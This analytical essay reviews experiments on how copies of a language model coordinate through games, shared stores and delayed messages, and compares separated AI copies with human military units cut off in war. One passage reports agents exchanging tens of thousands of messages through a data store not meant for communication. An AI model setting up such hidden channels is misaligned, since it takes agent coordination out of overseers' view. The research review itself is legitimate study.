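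Gemini reached the best joint result in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four kinds and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three. Some small models also did well when the best result came from both players making the same choice. In a stag hunt, where cooperating gives the best result but only if the partner cooperates too, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored 0.7 to 0.9. Scores hardly changed as the number of options rose from two to ten.

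People also match each other's choices well without talking. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people, using multiple-choice questions that around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had already answered. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. The paper measured the chance that two randomly chosen answers agree. When simply told to pick an option, the models agreed more often than the people. When told to coordinate, they agreed about as often as the people in Amsterdam but clearly less often than those in Nottingham, who often chose answers with a cultural meaning. The models tended to choose the middle option instead. When asked for the most culturally relevant option, they agreed as often as the people or more often.

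These figures pool seven models from three families, so they mainly show how well different models agree. When Aharon and colleagues used models from a single family, agreement rose substantially, which fits Sotala's argument about shared concepts. Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote elaborate justifications and then chose the first option listed.

Focal points helped much less on real terrain. Aharon and colleagues asked a model to guess from a map where searchers had found 65 missing hikers. Asking the model to pick a spot that stood out cut the average error by only 11 metres overall. In the 36 cases where the hiker was near a landmark or a similar feature, it cut the error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. B would know a copy's habits better than a hiker's, but a guess that far off would not help it find A.

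### Taking different roles

Three of the open models that Sinishaw and colleagues tested scored below −0.5 in games where copies earn most by choosing different options. Both copies tended to choose the same one. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, probably because the researchers queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the prompts named these roles, a copy could reason that Player 1 should take the first option and Player 2 the second. In their discussion, the researchers deny that the copies had a player number to distinguish them, but the score is hard to explain if that is true.

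Team games were harder for the models than two-player games. Only the 11 open models played in teams, because running the two frontier models would have cost too much. Two teams of two or three copies faced each other. With two options, eight of the 11 models did worse than the equilibrium in three of the six kinds of game. With three options, nearly every score fell below it. The two best models, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B, stayed clearly above it only in games where each team needs a certain number of members to pick an option. Gemma 4 e4B had scored −0.88 in the two-player game with different favourites, so results in pairs may be a poor guide to results in teams. Each team game ran only eight or nine times, so small differences are unreliable.

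*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a task that shows why large groups of copies struggle. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see each other's guesses or know how many agents there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If ten copies always guess alike, their total is a multiple of ten, so with a target of 63 they will jump between 60 and 70 and never hit it.

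Riedl ran 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 agents on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8%, so a group of 15 had just over a third of the odds of a group of three. Raising the model's randomness setting from the lowest value tested to the highest increased the odds by about half. When Riedl gave each agent a different invented personality and asked it to think about what the others might do, the agents settled into lasting, complementary roles.

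Identical machines can have the same problem on real roads. Hayler and colleagues describe a video of two self-driving Waymo cars that met at a narrow passage and hesitated, each trying to let the other go first.

### Knowing that the partner is a copy

In Cat and Dog, the game with the light and the wall, Alice can take a sure 5 points or send a signal that could win or lose 10. Hayler and colleagues first asked models to play well with a partner that someone else might have developed. As Alice, GPT-5.2 took the safe option about 75% of the time. When the researchers added that the partner was an identical instance of the same model, GPT-5.2 took it only about 5% of the time.

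Taking the risk made sense in principle if copies read the light alike. But GPT-5.2 now turned the light on for both cats and dogs, so the light carried no information. If Bob guesses anyway, he is right half the time and earns nothing on average. The animal probably influenced the choice of convention, since Alice may decide that the light naturally means whichever animal she sees. Bob has the same weights but hasn't seen the animal, so he can't reconstruct her choice.

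Another test by Hayler and colleagues supports this explanation. Each model wrote a program that played both roles, before any animal appeared. The researchers then paired the Alice from one program with the Bob from another that the same model had written separately. Programs by GPT-5.2 averaged 9.5 points together, and those by Gemini 3 Pro averaged 10, so both models had a stable convention when they chose it without seeing the animal. Other models lacked one. Programs by Claude Opus 4.5, for example, averaged −7.5 because most pairs read the light in opposite ways. The test used only three pairs of programs per model, so the evidence is thin.

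Hayler and colleagues also paired programs written by different models, which gives a rough measure of how much it helps to be copies. The table shows averages over five models, with standard errors in brackets.

| Game | Safe play earns | Two programs by the same model | Two programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 5 | 2.4 (±2.4) | −0.5 (±1.0) |
| A ten-round version | 50 | 76 (±14) | 25 (±14) |
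| Brittle Bridge | – | −86 (±50) | −147 (±41) |
| Narrow Tunnel | – | −24 (±9) | −22 (±4) |

In Brittle Bridge, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. In Narrow Tunnel, they have to swap places through a gap wide enough for one. Both games deduct a point per turn, and a collapse deducts 1,000. Sharing a model clearly helped only in the ten-round game. It made no difference in the tunnel, where one agent has to go first.

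The ten-round game is also the one that lets players learn what a signal means. When copies played it move by move instead of writing programs, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points out of 100 and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. When Alice couldn't see which signal her button produced on Bob's side, they still averaged 82 and 77, respectively. If A and B had a working link for a few exchanges before losing it, they could settle on a code by the same kind of repeated play.

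Hayler and colleagues tried to prevent failures by instructing the models not to rely on arbitrary conventions or roles. In the one-round game, the instruction cut the failure rate for copies of Grok 4.1 Fast from 53% to zero. In the ten-round game, it limited both models to about the safe 50 points. On the bridge, it raised Grok's failure rate from 14% to 30% because the copies waited for each other, like the Waymo cars.

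Newer models are not reliably better. With a partner who might be a stranger, GPT-5.6 Sol took the safe option only 6% to 11% of the time. Claude Opus 5 never took it when allowed little reasoning, but took it 74% of the time when allowed a lot.

### Facts scattered among copies

A and B will often have a channel but hold different facts. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 copies of one model. Each copy held an equal share of the data, and every copy had to give the complete answer. The easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, need only one copy to collect a result from each of the others. For tasks of middle difficulty, such as computing running totals, each copy mainly needs its neighbours' results. For the hardest, such as sorting a long list, any copy may need data from any other. The copies used direct messages, broadcasts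 or shared files, and anything sent in one round was available in the next.

Over 1,620 runs, 36.9% of answers were right with DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% with Qwen3-Next-80B. The table gives DeepSeek's results by number of copies.

| Copies | Easiest tasks | Middle tasks | Hardest tasks | Messages per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 62% | 36% | 3 |
| 5 | 72% | 55% | 17% | 8 |
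| 10 | 69% | 28% | 10% | 11 |
| 20 | 66% | 30% | 6% | 14 |
| 50 | 38% | 17% | 0% | 12 |
| 100 | 41% | 14% | 0% | 14 |

The amount of data grew with the number of copies, so part of the decline comes from larger tasks. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single copy. For GPT-OSS-120B, the single copy beat the group at every size and every level of difficulty. On the hardest tasks, with two copies' worth of data, the single copy was right 80% of the time and two copies that each held half were right 41% of the time. With fifty copies' worth, the single copy was right 27% of the time and the group 0%. One copy should therefore do the work if the link can carry all the data. A and B need to split the work only when the link can't, or when each has to act on the result at once.

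Liu and colleagues conclude that the copies are good at exchanging information and bad at combining it, but their count of failures only partly supports this. In the roughly 300 runs they classified, the most common problem, at 37%, was that a copy answered before it had enough information. One copy in a group of 100 did so after contacting only 28 others, and answered 208 when the correct answer was 114. In 30% of the runs the copies gave conflicting answers, and in 29% a copy had all the data but miscalculated, sometimes by as little as one. A run could show more than one problem. Missing facts were thus at least as common a cause as poor reasoning about facts a copy already had. In a group of 100, each copy sent only about 14 messages, though it had 99 partners.

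In these tests a copy could always ask again and get an answer. On a jammed link its requests could go unanswered, so it would be harder for the copy to judge when it had heard everything.

All three models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so these success rates are probably too low for current models. Higher success rates would not necessarily mean a smaller gap, because a stronger model also does better alone. Liu and colleagues left out closed models because of their cost. A later experiment included a leading closed model, but on a much simpler task.

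### Notes in a shared store

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran four agents at a time on the same model. Each had a short arithmetic task and access to a shared store that the prompt presented as the agent's own workspace. In one run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, two agents had to multiply the same two numbers, but one could work out only 34 and the other only 39. No prompt mentioned other agents. Each agent saved its number, looked at the store again, found the other number and answered 1,326.

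The researchers then gave each agent a private store with the same commands. Before this change, the pair had succeeded in 49 of 50 runs on one version of the test and 47 of 50 on another, which a second researcher had built separately. With private stores, the pair never succeeded on either version.

Success depended on the agents checking the store twice. Without the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting" in the prompt, the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions. Each agent still checked once at the start, when the store was empty, but then submitted before it could see what the others had written. This resembles the most common failure in the tests by Liu and colleagues, and one sentence in the prompt was enough to prevent it here.

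Some models wrote their half down in every run and others in none, and a provider's larger models were not consistently better than its smaller ones. But once another agent's entry was visible, agents read it in 493 of 501 runs.

Choosing the same names can help copies find each other's entries, but it can also make them overwrite each other's work. The pair found each other's numbers easily because both used the labels in their tasks. In the same run, the two other agents were working on different number sequences and both saved their result as "eighth_term", so the second result overwrote the first. The first agent later read 77 where it had written 52, noticed that 77 was wrong for its sequence and submitted 52. A and B could avoid such accidents if each added its own identifying number to every entry it wrote.

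METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July through a data store that was not meant for communication.

These results suggest that leading models can now combine two facts reliably if they remember to look for them. They don't show that a hundred copies could sort a long list together, because each agent in the pair needed only one number from the other. The store also never failed, so an agent that looked again always found what the others had written.

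### Replies that arrive late

Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, tested delay in a prisoner's dilemma like the air-defence battery example. Two agents running on the same model, either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, played for 60 simulated seconds. Each could switch between cooperating and exploiting once a second, but a switch took effect and reached the other agent only after a fixed delay. The agents knew about the delay and aimed only to maximise their own reward.

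Mutual cooperation was most common with no delay. It fell substantially at 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. With a 5-second delay, an agent could exploit its partner for several seconds before the partner retaliated. One agent took the lack of retaliation as a sign of patience and chose to exploit. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery at long delays to slower retaliation, which gave cycles of exploitation and revenge less chance to develop.

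The recovery may not last in a longer game. Nishimoto and colleagues counted cooperation over the final 20 seconds of each one-minute game, and a 20-second delay left time for only two or three replies in the whole game. They ran ten games per delay and gave every agent the same invented personality, which was agreeable, careless and anxious. A simple program also produced a U-shaped curve. It usually copied its partner's last move, but exploited its partner more often as the delay grew. The shape may therefore come from retaliation and have little to do with language models.

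The delay on a 300 km radio link is thousands of times shorter than the delays in these games. Messages between two submerged vehicles 10 km apart take 6.7 seconds to arrive, which is in the range where cooperation was lowest. But the finding applies only to copies with separate goals, because copies with the same goal gain nothing by exploiting a late reply.

### Why the results differ

In the tests by Sinishaw and colleagues, frontier copies coordinated almost perfectly in many games, while copies in Cat and Dog often failed, even when they knew that their partner was identical. One difference is that both copies in the first tests saw the same payoff table, so each could work out the answer from information it knew the other had. In Cat and Dog, Alice had seen something that Bob hadn't, and she let it shape a convention that he was supposed to share. This evidence suggests that A and B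 can rely on each other to follow the plan they both read at six o'clock, but if A invents a new signal after seeing the bridge fall, it should not assume that B would have invented the same one.

The wording of the context also matters. One sentence decided whether GPT-6 Astra's agents found each other's notes, and another cut GPT-5.2's safe choices from 75% to 5%. Hayler and colleagues found that translating the rules of Cat and Dog into German also shifted the models' choices, as did replacing a light that was on or off with one that was red or blue, though the payoffs stayed the same. Some of the programs mapped the animals to the signals in alphabetical order, which puts the cat first in English and the dog first in German (*Hund*, *Katze*). If copy A predicts copy B by asking what it would do itself, its prediction may be wrong even if A knows every fact that B has, because B read those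 facts in different words. A should run its prediction on B's actual orders and reports, as far as it has them, and not on its own summary.

The copies in these experiments exchanged no messages, messages that always arrived, or messages that arrived after a delay they knew about. None of the experiments tested frontier copies on a long task in which messages were lost at random, lost in bursts, or selectively blocked by an opponent. The agents in the shared-store test could take at most 20 steps. The copies also started from short prompts, whereas A and B are duplicates of one instance that had already read a night of reports. That common history should make them easier to predict, but none of these experiments measured by how much.

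To test whether copies coordinate better than different models with the same briefing, researchers could brief a frontier model for several hours, duplicate it, give the two copies a day-long task and block their messages for unpredictable periods. They would also need to run the task with two different models that had read the same briefing. If the copies did no better than that pair, most of the benefit would come from the shared briefing, which human officers can have too.

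## Whether copies are in the same position as human units

Human officers who have read the same briefing can still work together after losing contact. For most of history, messages travelled no faster than a horse, and armies developed methods for acting on late and partial news. Being copies of one another matters for AI units only if it helps them coordinate better than those methods do.

### How armies act on late and partial reports

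In the 1820s, the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz wrote in *On War* that many reports in war contradict each other, more are false and most are doubtful. He attributed this partly to fear, because frightened people believe bad news too easily and exaggerate it. He thought officers had to judge reports by their probability, and that inexperienced officers were in most danger when several false reports happened to agree.

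The military historian Martin van Creveld argued in *Command in War* (1985) that an organisation with too little information for its task must either process more information or redesign itself or the task so that it needs less. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine that opens with this passage, recommends the second. A headquarters that collects every report and issues every order reacts slowly, and it fails when the enemy interrupts its messages. Van Creveld also distinguished command by direction, by planning and by influence, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. Commanders who lead by influence set goals and leave the details to subordinates.

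Western armies now call this third style mission command. Its main tool is the commander's intent, which the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines as a concise statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. The statement should let subordinates act without further orders when the plan fails. It is probably too long if it exceeds a brief paragraph. Subordinates who can't reach the commander must depart from orders that no longer fit the situation, after weighing the benefit against the risk of disrupting coordination with other units. The army's 1905 regulations already told officers to avoid detailed instructions when the situation might change before an order arrived.

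Other methods reduce how much a cut-off unit has to decide. Standing orders fix the response to common events, such as an ambush. Units rehearse difficult operations so that each knows what the others will do next. Timed phases let them act together without a signal. In the First World War, artillery often moved its fire forward on a timetable so that infantry could advance close behind it. Infantry that fell behind lost this cover, because the gunners had no quick way to learn that it was delayed. Armies also exchange liaison officers, who live at a neighbouring headquarters and explain each side's plans to the other.

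Giving subordinates more freedom makes their actions harder to coordinate. In Israel's Sinai campaign of 1956, General Moshe Dayan gave his brigades considerable independence, and at one point one brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. The U.S. Army recommends tighter control for operations in which units depend closely on each other, such as river crossings, and looser control for pursuits.

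### Napoleon and Grouchy in 1815

Napoleon defeated a Prussian army at Ligny on 16 June 1815, and the next day he sent Marshal Grouchy after it with about 33,000 men. On 18 June, Napoleon attacked the Duke of Wellington at Waterloo while Grouchy was still following the Prussians, about 20 km away. Around noon, Grouchy heard the guns. One of his generals urged him to march towards them, but Grouchy refused because his orders were to pursue the Prussians.

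Grouchy caught up with one Prussian corps at Wavre and attacked it. The other three corps were on their way to Waterloo, where their attack on Napoleon's flank helped decide the battle. Napoleon wrote in the early afternoon to call Grouchy back, but the order took several hours to arrive. He won at Wavre the next day, after Napoleon had lost.

If Grouchy had been a copy of Napoleon, he would probably have understood his orders better. Napoleon's staff wrote him an order at ten that morning that told him both to head for Wavre and to draw closer to the emperor, and historians still argue about what it meant. But at noon even a perfect model of Napoleon's judgement would have sent him to Wavre, because Napoleon didn't yet know that the Prussians were coming. The French at Waterloo first saw them in the distance at about one o'clock, and Grouchy could not have inferred this from anything he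 knew. He might have taken a chance and marched toward the sound of the guns, but with muddy roads and Prussians in the way he might still have arrived too late.

The allies coordinated better, partly because of an agreement. Wellington had decided to fight at Waterloo after the Prussian commander, Blücher, promised to join him. In the evening, one of the approaching Prussian corps turned away because an officer had mistaken the wounded moving to the rear for a general retreat. Müffling, the Prussian liaison officer at Wellington's headquarters, could see that Wellington's line was still holding, so he rode over and persuaded the corps commander to return. The promise had brought the Prussians close to the battlefield, but correcting the false report required someone with a current view of the fighting.

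### What being copies adds

Officers in the same army often misread each other. In an experiment published in 2000, four US battalion commanders wrote orders for an invented battle, and their 16 company commanders had a week to plan from them. Each company commander then received two reports in which the original mission was blocked or already complete. In both cases, the battalion commander's intent still implied a course of action. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 decisions matched what they wanted, but only 11 remained after the investigators removed accidental or mistaken matches. Some mismatches arose because the two officers understood a technical term, such as "delay", differently. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and the length of service had no clear effect on the results.

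Copies should do better because they attach the same meaning to the same words, though nobody has given them this test. They would probably not match every time either, since copies in the Cat and Dog game chose signals that their partners could not read. *Command and Control Theory* uses the term "implicit communication" for mutual understanding that needs few messages. Marines acquire it through training and shared experience, while copies have much of it from the start. The U.S. Army warns that shared understanding fades unless commanders keep communicating. The same applies to copies, because their contexts diverge as soon as they separate.

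Copies can also prepare for many more situations. Suppose A and B want a million contingency plans of 300 tokens each. A thousand instances in a data centre, each writing 100 tokens a second, would finish them in 50 minutes, and the plans would fit on a memory card. A could then tell B which plan to use by sending a 20-bit number. A human officer with a laptop could look up the same number, so the copies' advantage is in writing the plans and quickly finding the right one. But no staff could check a million plans, and a bad one might go unnoticed until someone used it.

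| Human method | What copies gain | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's intent | Each copy reads it much as its author meant it | News that the situation behind it has changed |
| Standing orders | They can cover far more cases | A way to act on a case that only the other copy has seen |
| Rehearsals | Thousands of simulated ones before separating | Practice against what the enemy will really do |
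| Timed phases | Exact timing, and the same judgement about when to wait | Any sign that the other copy is late |
| Liaison officer | B's computer can run a second instance with A's context | Whatever A has learned since |

The liaison instance needs only computing time, whereas an army has to spare an experienced officer. It can tell B how A would interpret an order and what A would want protected first. But Müffling could see Wellington's line, while an instance in B's vehicle has no information about A's surroundings after the copies separate.

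Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 20 commanders each guard a post on a river, each has a 10% chance of mistaking a feint for the real attack, and the line holds if no more than five do. If they err independently, the line fails about 1% of the time. If they are copies that see the same thing and always err together, it fails 10% of the time. Copies do better when all 20 must be right at once, succeeding 90% of the time compared with 12% for independent commanders, much as shared mistakes helped A and B at the two bridges. Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes because they see different things. An army could reduce the risk of shared mistakes by running several different models, but those models would be worse at predicting each other.

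Clausewitz's warning about false reports that agree also applies to copies, because all those that see the same decoy may report a tank.

### The argument that copies act on old information

The case that copies are in much the same position as human units has three premises:

1. Units that act together well need the same current facts.
2. Those facts reach them over communication links.
3. In a war, physics and the enemy make links slow, thin or unreliable.

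If these premises are true, separated copies must act on old and partial information, but there is a serious objection to each premise.

### Plans instead of facts

One objection to the first premise is that prediction and prior plans can replace many messages, and plans that cover more events can do so for longer. Suppose an event that the plan doesn't cover has a 5% chance of happening each hour. The plan then lasts four hours about 81% of the time, but three days only 2.5% of the time. If the copies' million plans cut the hourly chance to 1%, their plan lasts three days 48% of the time.

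However, a plan that covers an event helps a copy only if it knows the event has happened, and B doesn't know that the bridge has fallen. The first premise is still too broad, because copies need to share a new fact only when one of them has seen it and the other's best action depends on it. That may happen once a week in a quiet sector and every few minutes in a battle.

### Seeing instead of being told

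The second premise leaves out what each copy can see for itself. B would not need A's warning if it could see the bridge itself. In clear air, a camera 1,000 metres up can see the ground out to about 113 km, beyond which the Earth's curvature hides it. To see a bridge 300 km away, the camera would have to be about 7,000 metres up. Cheap drones could give every copy a wide view, and two copies that see the same thing will usually draw the same conclusion.

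But unless B is on board the aircraft, it must receive the pictures over a link, which the enemy can jam. Satellite images also arrive by radio, although B can receive a broadcast without giving away its position. The enemy can also counter the sensors themselves, for example with smoke, decoys or air defence. Grouchy could hear that a battle had begun, but not that the Prussians were marching towards it.

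B also can't observe some important facts from outside, such as A's fuel level or an order that A received five minutes ago. Better sensors reduce what A has to report, perhaps greatly for terrain and enemy vehicles, but less for facts about A itself.

### Short messages, jamming and fibre

The third premise faces the most objections. One is that a few bits are often enough. Grouchy needed only a sentence saying that the Prussians were marching on Waterloo. It reached him late because it went by horse, and even a badly jammed radio could have delivered it in seconds. A low-bandwidth link can therefore remove much of the disadvantage of separation, provided that A knows which fact matters to B and the link doesn't fail completely.

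Jamming can also block the jamming side's own radios on the same frequencies, and the other side can locate and attack a jammer because it transmits strongly. An enemy therefore has good reason not to jam every frequency everywhere all day. If the jamming stops for one second a minute, a link of 2,000 bits per second carries about 118 tokens in that second, enough for several warnings.

This is a good reason to expect gaps in communication, but the enemy chooses when they come, so the defenders have to be ready for them at any moment. An attacker can give its own units a timetable for the first half hour of an attack, then jam communications during that half hour, when the defenders have most to tell each other.

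The strongest objection is that an AI need not be spread out. An army could run every instance in a few data centres joined by fibre, where they could share contexts as freely as in Patel's imagined firm. Vehicles and drones would only collect data and carry out commands. Most of the information used for planning supplies, analysing intelligence or defending computer networks arrives by cable anyway, so the conclusion that copies must act on old information largely fails for those tasks.

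The coordination problem returns when the AI has to move something at the front. Signals usually travel the last stretch to a vehicle by radio, and Ukraine's drones showed how much an army can lose when the one good link to its aircraft stops working. Data centres and cables also stay in one place, so an enemy can find and attack them. The obvious safeguard is to put a copy on board that takes over when the link fails. That copy has only the context it held when the link failed, so it is in the same position as a human unit that has lost contact.

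With these corrections, the conclusion applies only to copies at or near the front while their links are down, and only to facts they can neither see nor predict.

### How much speed and intelligence would win

Even if copies coordinate better than people, the military gain might be small. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House research centre, expects an AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks to bring real but limited advantages. Opponents avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a good part of the time. It could find the route through a well-prepared defence with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. Speed would not help much, because every new weapon leads to countermeasures, as drones led to jammers and nets in Ukraine. Modern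 firepower would keep destroying the AI's machines, so how quickly factories could replace them would limit how fast it could fight.

A side can lose often and still win a war, though. If it wins 55% of its fights, and the fights are independent and equally important, it wins the majority of 100 fights about 82% of the time and the majority of 1,000 almost always. *Command and Control Theory* similarly claims that a small advantage in speed can quickly become decisive if a force exploits it repeatedly. Weisiger himself expects large gains against weak armies.

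For copies, the assumption of independence is the weak point. An enemy that finds a way to fool one copy can try it on all of them, and the 55% could fall everywhere at once. Weisiger thinks a newly deployed AI would likely have blind spots of this kind.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, a 2023 article in the Texas National Security Review, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It argues that AI has succeeded in business because companies have plentiful data and clear goals, whereas war is full of surprises and its aims are disputed. It cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel on the software for America's planned missile defence. Parnas objected that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before it was needed in war, and that a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time to fix it. In Vietnam, programmers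 had been able to correct military software in the field.

Parnas's objection applies strongly to copies, because they would all take the same undiscovered fault into their first battle and an enemy could jam the links needed to send the correction. Other parts of the article are more dated. It lists reliance on common sense and broad background knowledge among the reasons why command decisions don't suit AI, but language models have since improved a great deal at tasks that need both. According to the article, AI will work better in logistics, administration and intelligence, where the work is more predictable. Much of that work could run in data centres.

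Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, expects much larger gains in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He thinks human-level AI could shorten military innovation from decades to weeks, and that factories, laboratories and test ranges would then become the bottleneck. Yet he compares an AI without modern networking to "a brilliant but blind strategist" and wants satellite links on every American military platform. He therefore accepts the second premise, that facts have to travel over links. His remedy depends on the kind of satellite service that both armies in Ukraine lost in 2026.

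The loyal copies in Shulman's superorganisms would have another advantage, since a commander would have less reason to fear disobedience or desertion. That advantage doesn't depend on a working link as long as the copies' goals stay the same. Copies can also make local decisions quickly without a link. If B's own scouts report an ambush on the northern road, B can plan another route within seconds, while a human staff might take many minutes. B would still have to choose that route without knowing which other bridges A has seen fall.
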